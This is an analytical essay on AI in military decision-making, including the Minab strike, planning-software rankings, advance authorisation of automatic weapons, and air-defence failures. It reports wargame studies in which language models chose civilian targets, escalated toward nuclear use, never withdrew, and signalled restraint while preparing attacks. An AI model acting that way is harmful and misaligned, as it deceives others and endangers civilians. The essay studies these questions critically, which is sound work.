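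Centcom's procedures did include a check of the better kind. The legal scholar Natali Gbele, in *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), cites reporting that officers should consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, when target information is out of date, but someone first has to notice that it is. Doctrine also provides for "target vetting", in which officials review new imagery and any disagreement about what a target is. Vetting is formally optional, though a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it before the first day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom did vet targets before the war, and if the school was among them, the vetting failed too.

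Designers of an approval chain can test it by asking each reviewer which source, other than the record under review, would have shown that the record was wrong. Reviewers who cannot name one may still do useful work, but they should not count as checks on the target's identity.

### Applying the five conditions

The New York Times reported that in 2019 an analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school. The analyst could perhaps have pressed harder, but there was no strike to refuse then, and the public accounts don't suggest that the analyst had the authority to change the entry. Investigators traced the remark years later, but it had been of no use to the targeting staff.

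The targeting staff did not know what the building was, and some of them did not know what Maven would check. The second problem is easier to prevent, because a supplier or an instructor could have explained Maven's checks in an afternoon. The staff were also short of time, although Albergotti's account of the usual reviews suggests that they should have had a day or two for a second look. It is unclear whether a junior officer could have taken a doubtful building off the list. Anyone who had that authority and saw a warning about old data bears some of the blame.

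The commanders had the authority to decide on the strike, and American doctrine makes them responsible for that decision and requires them to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. No public evidence shows that any of them knew the building was a school. But if CNN's sources are right, they knew they were relying on information nobody had checked for years, which was enough to require a closer look.

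Lack of time is a weak excuse for the commanders, because Washington chose the day the war began. Planners had a reason to hit many targets at once, as they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But buildings don't move, and leaving the doubtful ones until the third day would have done the campaign little harm. The commanders could surely have refused one target out of more than a thousand, though refusing the pace of the whole assault would have been much harder. Responsibility for that pace, and for the staffing cuts, lies with people above them.

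Palantir had no authority to approve a strike. But some of its employees work inside Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so the company was well placed to learn what users expected. If those employees knew that officers were counting on Maven to catch old data and did not correct them, Palantir shares the moral blame, whatever its contract says. Its denial is stronger if they did not know.

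### Mistake or crime?

An honest mistake can still breach the duty to verify targets, and Human Rights Watch argued in March that the strike breached it even if nobody meant to hit a school. Gbele adds that the duty covers software too, so commanders have to assess whether a system that shapes their intelligence is reliable. She also notes that journalists identified the school from public sources, which makes it difficult to argue that the Pentagon could not have.

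That argument fails even given the number of targets. If a basic search of maps and recent images took ten minutes per target, twenty people could have covered 1,000 targets in a little over eight hours. At an hour per target, they would have needed 50 hours each. Either would have been feasible before the war, because the attacker chose when to start it.

Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny at least a conscious acceptance of the risk.

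The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a similar conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. According to Gulf News, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the base. Reuters reports in The Straits Times (*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*) that the mission also found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly.

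The finding is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it as the work of a biased council. The charge of bias is not very persuasive, since the mission accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in the same report. The mission also says that the United States was acting on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This claim calls for caution, because the accounts from Bloomberg and CNN do not mention such intelligence. If it is true, someone had considered the site recently, and a forgotten entry does not fully explain the strike.

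*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), an essay on a Duke University website, objects that critics allege war crimes without knowing the key facts. It cites Cooper's statement that the building stood on an "active" IRGC cruise missile base. Satellite images count against that description, because they show that walls had separated the school from the base for about nine years. But the essay is right that crucial facts are missing, above all what the warnings said. A warning that the entry for this building was seven years old would be strong evidence of recklessness. A general warning that much of the list needed work would be weaker evidence, though a commander who attacks a thousand places after reading it has accepted that some of the entries may be wrong.

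Even recklessness may not meet the Rome Statute's test of intent and knowledge, but Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a reckless attack may still be criminal.

### The same strike without Maven

Much of this could have happened without any AI. The entry was wrong before Centcom's staff loaded it into Maven, and the analyst's tool would have lacked a link to the database in any case. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies took more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets.

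In a close precedent, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases used to check it still showed the embassy at its former address. (China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.) Several reviewers who relied on the same wrong information also missed the error, and no language model was involved.

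If the officials are right, automation made matters worse at Minab by letting a small staff assemble a very long list in minutes and by leading some of them to believe, wrongly, that a check was taking place. The older, slower method would have given people more chances to look at a recent photograph, but it would not have ensured that anyone did. It is doubtful that this method would have caught the mistake, because people had reviewed the building repeatedly for years without correcting the entry.

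Software could have done that part well, because comparing old and new satellite images and looking up a thousand addresses on a public map are tedious for people but fairly easy for a computer. In June the Pentagon introduced a project along these lines. Such a tool would need evidence from outside the database, or it would rely on the same record it was meant to check. It would also have to be able to hold a target back until somebody had resolved the doubt. According to CNN's sources, Centcom's commanders already had a warning and were free to carry on without addressing it.

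## Delegating the choice of a course of action

Software has begun to draft the courses of action that commanders choose from. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired a team including Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build Thunderforge, a set of language-model agents that would draft plans and orders and test them in automated wargames. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) distinguishes systems like this from those that only collect and display information, because planning systems shape the commander's options. Thunderforge keeps a person in the loop, but how much that person decides depends on how much of the choice the software made when it drew up the options.

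### Prediction and judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, give a well-known reason for expecting people to keep this choice. They divide any decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, which roughly match Boyd's four stages.

Prediction here means filling in missing information. A classifier that names the object in a photograph is predicting, and so is a program that estimates where a convoy will be at dusk. Judgement means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference with an umbrella. A forecast gives the chance of rain, but somebody has to decide whether the risk of getting wet justifies carrying an umbrella. If the chance is 40%, two people can correctly make different choices. Someone who thinks getting wet is four times as bad as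 carrying an umbrella should take one, because the chance of rain is above 25%. Someone who thinks getting wet is only twice as bad should leave it at home, because the chance is below 50%.

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay expect easier prediction to make people more important in war, because someone must decide what to do about each new prediction. This is a good argument that the need for human judgement will grow, but it doesn't guarantee that enough people will be available to provide it. A staff whose software drafts a hundred plans in a morning needs more judgement than it did last year, but it may still have only the same three officers to assess them.

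People can also exercise judgement in advance. If a commander can say exactly which action should follow which situation, a machine can apply that one judgement to thousands of cases. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) expresses this as a rule of the form "if X then Y", and adds that the machine also needs plenty of data to distinguish X from other situations. Goldfarb and Lindsay combine these two requirements in a grid. Logistics is their example, and the other three tasks below are more specific versions of their examples.

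| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement easy to define | Logistics: automate | Air defence: automation is risky |
| Judgement difficult | Targeting in a city: people and machines work together | Crisis bargaining: people have the advantage |

An army has years of records of how much fuel its units burn, and everyone agrees that units should not run out. Air defence also has a clear aim, to destroy missiles and spare airliners, but real attacks are rare, so designers rely on test ranges and simulations. In a city, drones and intercepted calls supply more data than anyone can read, but it is hard to decide how much danger to residents is acceptable to kill a sniper. The law forbids civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but it does not define how much harm a given advantage justifies. In a nuclear crisis there are few precedents to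 learn from, and a cabinet may not agree on what it would give up for peace.

A task's position in the grid can change within a day. A ship in the open ocean can treat almost anything fast and low as a missile, but the same rule is dangerous near an airport. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that a clever adversary will also change a problem once software gets good at solving it. If militiamen learn that a program picks out their lorries, they may switch to ambulances, which makes the data worse and the judgement harder.

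*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* lists eight conditions that suit a task to machine learning, and war fails nearly all of them. Two of the eight are now weaker objections because they apply to systems that could not handle long chains of reasoning or explain their answers. Current language models do both, although an explanation may not be the real cause of the answer. The other objections are stronger. Wars supply few comparable examples and poor feedback, and what worked one month may fail the next because the enemy noticed it.

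### A ranking contains a judgement

Planning software usually ranks the plans, which requires some measure of what their outcomes are worth. This complicates the division of labour that the distinction between prediction and judgement suggests, in which the machine forecasts what each plan would do and the commander picks one.

Suppose an enemy company holds a town that a brigade needs to cross. The software forecasts the results of three plans, and every forecast is correct. It then gives each plan a penalty score, with one point for each soldier killed and further points for civilian deaths and days lost, and selects the plan with the lowest score.

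| Plan | Forecast | Civilian death 0.1, day 1 | Civilian death 1, day 1 | Civilian death 1, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, then assault | 1 day, 4 soldiers and 30 civilians killed | **8** | 35 | 36 |
| Assault without bombing | 3 days, 12 soldiers and 8 civilians killed | 15.8 | 23 | **26** |
| Surround the town and wait | 14 days, 2 soldiers and 5 civilians killed | 16.5 | **21** | 35 |

Each set of weights ranks a different plan first from the same forecasts. If a programmer at the supplier chose 0.1, the programmer decided that a civilian's death matters a tenth as much as a soldier's. A colonel who sees only "recommended: bomb, then assault" may believe that she is making the value judgement herself, and may approve the plan for her own reasons. But 22 more civilians will die than if her screen had listed an assault without bombing first, and she may never learn that the ranking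 depended on a number in a settings file.

Goldfarb and Lindsay could reply that somebody still made the judgement, and they say that the open question for any AI is who makes it and when. This preserves the distinction as a difference between two sorts of question, but not as a boundary between a machine and a commander. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing "elements of judgment deeper into the system", which fits the colonel's case. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve strategic planning but says that nobody can rely on it for judgement. If the planning tool ranks its plans, however, it is hard to use it for planning without relying on it for some judgement.

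The colonel can recover much of the choice. She can set the weights before she sees any plans, ask for the forecasts in no particular order, or run the ranking again with different weights. If the same plan ranks first every time, the weights hardly matter and she can concentrate on whether the forecasts are right. None of these steps would reveal a plan that the software never generated, such as a two-day truce to let the residents leave.

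A language model makes her task harder because it has no settings file that lists a weight such as 0.1. Its priorities come from its training and instructions, and nobody can read them directly. The practical way to find out how a model weighs civilian deaths against speed is to give it many decisions and see what it picks.

### Language models as commanders

Drinkall had language models act for the warring nations in 90 simulated conflicts set in three regions. The models chose from a fixed catalogue of actions over many turns. Drinkall used the ordinary public versions of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

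Two of Drinkall's measures concern the law. The civilian target rate records attacks on civilian objects, and the dual-use target rate records attacks on objects that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as power stations and bridges. "Dual-use" has no legal meaning, because the law of war treats a bridge either as a military objective or as a civilian object, but such targets call for more care because civilians depend on them. The other two measures are the mean and maximum number of civilian deaths that the simulation assigned to the actions the models chose.

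All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, nearly four times Gemini-2.5's 0.90. Its average casualty value was 28.4, against 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the simulations, the average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

American forces use a similar casualty estimate, and a strike that would exceed a set limit needs approval from the defence secretary or the president. Drinkall cites research that puts one such threshold at 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and LLaMA-3.1's average action would have fallen just below it. The comparison is loose because real limits vary between campaigns and the model's casualties were simulated.

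Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk. The gap between the models supports this. It also matches the colonel's problem, since a procurement office that swaps one model for another may be changing the 0.1 without knowing it. Scale AI has already built Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training for military planning. That training may have made the model more careful about civilians or less so, and Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how adapted systems behave. The rise in casualties over time is harder to interpret because wars often get more brutal as they go on. Without human officers playing the same games, it is unclear whether the models were drifting or responding to a worsening war much as people would.

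In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a bigger crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers loosely based on those of the Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, without numbers, so that the models had to judge for themselves which were more severe. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one to imitate an accident. The opponent saw the attack but could not know it was unintended.

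The models signalled restraint while preparing attacks, and threats more often provoked escalation than compliance. Payne reports that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, and under pressure they at most reduced the violence.

A planning tool with this habit would be a poor adviser, since withdrawal is sometimes the best plan. But the habit may partly reflect the game, because each of Payne's games ended with a winner, and a player has less reason to back down than a government with cities to lose. The deception is also less alarming than it sounds, because commanders routinely mislead their enemies, and the games don't show that a model would mislead its own commander.

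The most useful result for anyone buying such a system is that deadlines changed how the models performed. In games with no time limit, Claude Sonnet 4 won every match and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude's win rate fell to 33% and GPT-5.2's rose to 75%. Payne describes one model as apparently passive in open-ended scenarios but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. The samples are small (75% is six wins out of eight), and the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, such as what was at stake. Still, real headquarters almost always work under deadlines, and a navy that tests a planning model without them should not assume it knows how the model behaves with them.

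Older studies had similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found several models prone to escalate in simple conflicts, and that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are long out of date.

### What a simulation leaves out

Payne's models had the powers of a head of state but no staff, lawyers or allies. At a real headquarters, a model would more likely suggest a plan for people to amend. They might catch a bad suggestion, or accept one they would never have thought of themselves. An experiment on the model alone can't show which is more common.

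The opponents were models too, so a tactic that worked against Gemini might fail against a frightened general. The designer of a simulation also writes the list of actions. A model can choose to bomb a water plant if that option is on the list, but this choice is weak evidence of how often the model would propose it unprompted.

No test can fully reproduce the war it prepares for. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* describes how David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would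 leave no time for such repairs, and nobody could test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. His objection applies fully to a model that would advise a president once, but with less force to a model that plans supply runs for months, since its users can find and correct its faults.

For these reasons, bad behaviour in a simulation is more informative than good behaviour. If a model bombs a clinic in a game, its training does not reliably prevent this. But 30 runs in which a model chose no civilian target do not rule out that it would choose one about one time in ten, and the real situation may resemble none of those runs.

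### An agent is not a lieutenant

Under mission command, officers routinely delegate choices to fallible people. Boyd described this as a contract in which the subordinate agrees to serve her superior's intent and he agrees to give her wide freedom in how she does it. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed the idea partly because nineteenth-century armies had become too fast and too spread out to direct from one place. Today's headquarters have much the same problem. If a captain can order a lieutenant to open a road without telling him how, why can't she give the same order to an AI agent?

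Part of the answer is shared training. The captain has watched her lieutenant on exercises for a year and knows that he rushes when he is tired. Testing an agent may give better evidence of competence than this, because engineers can run it through the same task ten thousand times. But Boyd thought the strength of the German system lay in what people left unstated. Soldiers who have trained together tend to fill gaps in an order the same way, and an agent may fill them differently. Its supplier can also replace it over a weekend with a new version that the captain doesn't know as she knows her lieutenant.

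Trust also depends on the subordinate understanding the commander's intent. In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues use, this intent states the purpose, method and end state of an operation, so that subordinates can act without further orders. For example, a captain orders a lieutenant to open the road by noon so that ambulances can reach the front. The lieutenant finds people alive under a collapsed house that blocks the road. He digs them out and opens the road at two, because he knows that the purpose of the order was to save lives. A good language model that had read the whole order might well do the same. But if the system passes only "clear route, deadline 12:00" to the program that steers the bulldozers, that program will choose what to do without any information about the purpose.

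People also misread a commander's intent, and *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* fairly describes misalignment as a problem between humans before it is one between humans and machines. Judged only on how well it interprets intent, an agent might one day deserve more freedom than a mediocre lieutenant.

A court can convict a lieutenant but not a software agent. Punishment gives people a reason to be careful, and designers can serve that purpose with software by correcting a faulty agent or withdrawing every copy of it the same day. But punishment also gives victims someone who answers for what happened, which withdrawing the software does not do.

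Drinkall quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli, who says that international humanitarian law addresses only human beings. A lieutenant ordered to shell a hospital therefore has his own duty to refuse. Designers can make an agent refuse too, but it has no duty to do so, and nobody can charge it if it complies.

Only the captain, therefore, can be held to Boyd's contract. She can sensibly give an agent tasks for which she would accept sole responsibility, such as finding a route for a supply convoy. If she asks it to choose which house to attack, she has less to rely on than she had with the lieutenant. She would need to write down limits that he would have understood without being told, which looks more like the detailed orders that mission command was supposed to replace.

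### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues object to the idea of "meaningful human control". They argue that as machines do more by themselves, the human role shifts from controlling them to commanding them, so demanding control would lose much of the machines' military value. They note that the United Nations group of experts on autonomous weapons has also moved away from the phrase and now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

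Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, meaningful human command, which builds on mission command. The commander establishes the intent, assigns roles, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. They then ask whether a machine can meet the principles that Western armies attach to mission command, including trust, shared understanding, disciplined initiative and acceptance of risk. For several of these, they answer "Yes and No", depending on what the machine does and on its role beside people.

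The proposal describes an officer's work with forty drones better than the word "control" does, since she can't steer them all at once. It also puts the important human decisions early, when she still has time to think. But "Yes and No" is an uncomfortable answer for a principle on which the whole method depends. Australian doctrine treats trust as mutual and says that mission command is impossible without a clear intent. If a machine can satisfy a principle in one setting but not another, the officer needs to know which setting she is in before she delegates.

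Replacing the word "control" with "command" also carries a risk. "Control" at least prompts an inspector to ask whether the officer could have stopped the machine, whereas she can hold command on paper while twenty drones pursue an aim that she stated badly. The proposal is best read as an addition to the requirement of control. An officer who sets the intent for a group of drones should also be able to change it while they are flying, or else accept that she has authorised everything they may do until they land.

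### Overworked corporals and meddling generals

Delegating choices to software also changes which people make the remaining ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay's grid predicts that some will move up the chain of command and others down. If commanders can state a judgement in advance, it makes sense to do so once, at the top, and let the machines apply it everywhere. If they can't, somebody has to judge each case, often the most junior person present.

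*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* is pessimistic about how such delegation would affect Krulak's "strategic corporal". In a firefight, she would have to judge whether a prediction is reliable, whether acting on it is ethical, and whether to adjust the system because the situation has changed. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly say she must be a talented hacker as well as a military genius. Johnson doubts that recruitment and training can produce enough such people. He also fears that corporals under pressure will alter the software without permission, which could make one platoon's machines work against the aims of the whole force.

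Johnson's "tactical generals" are senior commanders who are tempted to make their subordinates' decisions for them. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, the French Army has already observed that centralising digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates. Johnson draws on Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, to argue that complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another are hard to run either from the centre or from below, because local staff can't see the whole system and the centre can't see local faults.

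A general can do little good by taking over his platoons' decisions. If he has 30 platoons and each faces a choice every ten minutes, he would have to make three decisions a minute. In practice he will interfere with the platoon he happens to be watching, and it will slow down to wait for him.

The burden on the corporal is the more serious worry, because telling her to show restraint cannot relieve it. Commanders can reduce it by not leaving certain judgements to her. For instance, someone with the authority and time to decide should set how much danger to civilians is acceptable, and that limit should be the same for every platoon. The corporal is better placed to see whether the crowd in the courtyard is a militia or a funeral. To act on what she sees, she needs the power to stop an attack, which she can have without being able to change the software's settings.

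## Authorising machine action in advance

In advance authorisation, a person sets the conditions under which a machine will later act without further human approval. A commander who sets one limit for every platoon makes part of each corporal's decision before the fighting starts, but she can also make the whole decision to fire in advance. Navies have relied on advance authorisation for decades in their last line of defence against missiles.

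*Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that after someone deploys such a weapon, there is a period in which it can apply force without direct human approval. During that period, the person can control it only through what she decided beforehand and any power she has to stop it.

### Mode, sector, target and time

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, is the simplest case. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, describes such weapons as a final protection against threats seconds from impact, responding automatically and faster than humans can react. Watts reports in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to the British Parliament, that Phalanx can track up to six targets at once and, in automatic mode, engage incoming missiles without immediate supervision.

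The officer who switches on a ship's Phalanx gun decides its mode, target type and duration of operation, or accepts what the last crew decided. The mode determines whether the gun waits for a sailor to fire it or fires by itself. A person can still abort in automatic mode, so American Security Project's *Hyperwar* lists Phalanx as a weapon with a human on the loop. The targets are small, fast objects heading for the ship, and the authorisation lasts until somebody switches the gun off or changes its mode.

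The sector is the part of the sky and sea into which the gun may fire, and it matters most when friendly forces are near. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in an automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The gun fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit the Missouri.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, runs "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* fact file. Crews can set finer conditions for automatic fire by entering rules that match contacts by speed, height, range and direction. A captain might authorise automatic fire at any contact below 50 metres that approaches from the north at more than 600 metres a second, and reserve all other firing decisions for herself.

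Israel's Iron Dome intercepts short-range rockets. It predicts where each one will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground, so somebody had to decide beforehand which places to defend. Public accounts differ on how often an operator also approves the interceptor's launch.

PAX observes that defences against incoming projectiles have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. One good reason is that a missile has nobody aboard, so a correct shot kills no one and many wrong ones only waste ammunition. Bode and Watts (2021), however, examine 28 air defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* and argue that decades of automation have gradually reduced human control over particular uses of force. Both views can be right, because armed forces also use these systems against aircraft, which usually carry people.

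Defenders of advance authorisation reply that human control never required a person to approve an attack at the last second. An article in War on the Rocks argues that people can exercise judgement when they develop, test or field a system. Another article there describes the accountable human role as authorising force before anyone deploys the weapon. This is reasonable, but human control then depends entirely on the earlier decision, which the officer makes about contacts that have not yet appeared.

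### From loop to arrow

Some officers expect this arrangement to spread well beyond ships' guns. White (2026), the deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, argued in November that Boyd's loop is shrinking into a one-way arrow, which he calls "predict-act". He describes three stages:

1. Observation and orientation merge into "recognition". The F-35 fighter, for example, combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor.
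2. Recognition becomes anticipation. In Ukraine, software shares target data among drones and reassigns their roles before jamming takes effect.
3. Anticipation and decision collapse into prediction. The machine calculates a single best outcome and gives it a confidence score. If the score passes a preset threshold, the machine acts.

White says the third stage is different because the prediction triggers the action automatically, with no human decision in between. Confidence scores don't distinguish it, since weather forecasts have them too. The person's job is to set the conditions in advance.

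White counts Phalanx, Aegis and Iron Dome as early examples, which stretches the term. Phalanx predicts where a missile will be in the next second, and physics limits where the missile can go. The systems White worries about would predict what an enemy commander will do and act first, even though he might still change his mind. A good record against missiles is therefore almost no evidence of how well a machine would predict intentions. White names no fielded system that launches a pre-emptive attack on its own.

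In a reader's comment beneath White's article, Bill Ault objects to the first stage. He thinks a fused picture is only better-curated observation. Orientation is the process of deciding which oddities matter and when to abandon the current explanation, and merging it with observation may bypass that process without making it faster. Ault adds that a confidence score reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people settled months or years earlier.

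His second point suggests a small correction to his first. The machine does have an orientation, but its developers fixed it before the operation began. A trained pilot also breaks away from what looks like a missile without deliberating, but he can notice afterwards that it was a flare and react differently next time. A predict-act system with a frozen model will react the same way until somebody changes the model.

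White also cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experienced leaders often decide by recognising a pattern rather than comparing options. Ault replies that Klein's experts also notice when something they expected is missing, run the plan through in their heads to see where it fails, and build a story about causes. A machine that matches patterns therefore does only part of what they do.

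### What a threshold says about costs

In a predict-act system, the threshold is the human decision. A hypothetical calculation shows what goes into it.

Suppose the machine gives each track, meaning each object it is following, a probability *p* of being hostile. Let C1 be the cost of a wrongful attack and C2 the cost of a missed threat. If the machine attacks, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1, because the attack is wrong only if the track is harmless. If it holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Attacking costs less when *p* × C2 is larger than (1 − *p*) × C1, which rearranges to:

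*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Suppose a small drone is flying towards a ship. If the harm of shooting down a harmless drone is rated 1 and the harm of failing to stop an armed one is rated 9, the machine should fire when the probability that the drone is armed exceeds 10%. If the object might instead be a light aircraft with a family aboard, and somebody rates the harm of a wrongful attack at 90, the threshold rises to 90/99, or about 91%. The threshold rises only because a person rated a wrongful attack as more harmful, since the sensors and the enemy are the same in both cases.

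A missed threat kills the captain's own crew, while a wrongful attack kills strangers. Because the captain has a duty to protect her crew, she may well give too little weight to the strangers' deaths. This is a good reason for someone above her to decide how the two errors are weighed against each other, or at least to know how she weighs them.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio that a threshold implies. An officer who sets the threshold at 99% has treated a wrongful attack as 99 times as bad as a missed threat, whether or not she thought of it that way. If she lowers it by nine points to 90%, the ratio drops to 9, one-eleventh of what it was.

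White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a murky crisis and accept less in a fast defensive battle. The calculation supports him, but it includes only two options, and an officer can often wait, send a warning or move the ship instead. Commanders still have a legal duty to verify a target, whatever the result. The calculation also assumes that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right, but whether it does depends on where the machine is operating.

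### What an alarm is worth

In a second hypothetical case, a detector catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Its maker could fairly describe it as 99% accurate. The table shows the results when it examines 10,000 tracks in two places.

| Setting | Hostile tracks | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tracks are hostile | 5,000 | 4,950 | 50 | 99% |
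| One track in a hundred is hostile | 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |

An alarm is worth less where real targets are rare, as with the yellow boxes around launchers. Test ranges tend to resemble the first row, because nobody funds an exercise with almost no attacks. If a navy tunes its threshold on the range and then sails into a busy strait, its machine will report 99% confidence in alarms that are right only half the time.

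Like a human reviewer, a second detector of the same quality would help greatly if it had separate evidence. It would confirm about 98 of the 99 correct alarms and only one of the 99 false ones, so an alarm raised by both detectors would again be correct about 99% of the time.

In real wars, friendly flights can outnumber enemy missiles by far more. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Army's Patriot air defence system after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. If the hypothetical detector examined every flight once, it would flag about 410 of them along with the nine missiles, so about 2% of its alarms would be right.

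Patriot did much better than that. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 flights. But it fired so rarely that these two made up 18% of its engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calls unacceptable. A commander deciding whether to let the system fire by itself needs to know both figures.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air defence system afloat. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) concluded that the system had worked as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. Those data showed an airliner climbing normally in its assigned airway and transmitting a civilian identification signal.

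Vincennes was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. A sailor picked up a military identification signal, probably from a fighter on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. The crew then mistook the airliner for an F-14. Captain Will Rogers could have fired when it was 20 nautical miles away but decided to wait. Inside 15 miles, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was losing height. Rogers turned the firing key about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected the flight, but he had less than one minute to decide.

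Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure they know what is happening may reject data that don't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the true altitude on a console in front of him but didn't check it, because he trusted the men making the reports. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time.

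It is therefore fair to say that the crew misread correct data, but this slightly understates the software's part in the error. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, adds that the software had reassigned the airliner's original track number to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about that number, he was told that the aircraft was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. This may explain how the error started, but not why the petty officer kept repeating it when the correct height was available at his own station. *Machine Failing (2024)* goes further and argues that choices by procurement officials and contractors set the crew up to fail.

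The frigate USS Sides was tracking the same aircraft with less capable equipment. Her captain, David Carlson, saw that it was climbing steadily and had none of the radar emissions expected from an F-14, and he correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He said nothing because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

Aegis had the right data on Flight 655, but whether an automatic system would have spared the airliner depends on the rule its owners gave it. Under standing guidance, American ships in the Gulf labelled all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987, commanders also received revised rules stressing that they need not wait to be shot at. If Aegis had been instructed to fire at any assumed enemy that came within ten miles and ignored repeated warnings, it would have fired at the airliner without any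 confusion. An instruction to hold fire on a climbing contact with a civilian signal would have saved the airliner, at some risk from an enemy who imitated both.

The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry thought the crew would probably have acted the same way even if nobody had reported an F-14. If he was right, the guidance did as much harm as the misreading. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, ordered his staff to correct the guidance.

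### Patriot, 2003

In Iraq, Patriot made the first mistake and people accepted the error. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that an operator must authorise each engagement in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from a contractor that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence its actions.

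After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted Patriot's automatic mode more and trained its crews less. Hawley had warned colleagues of the consequences in 1992. In March 2003, Patriot's software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence and did so, killing both men in the Tornado.

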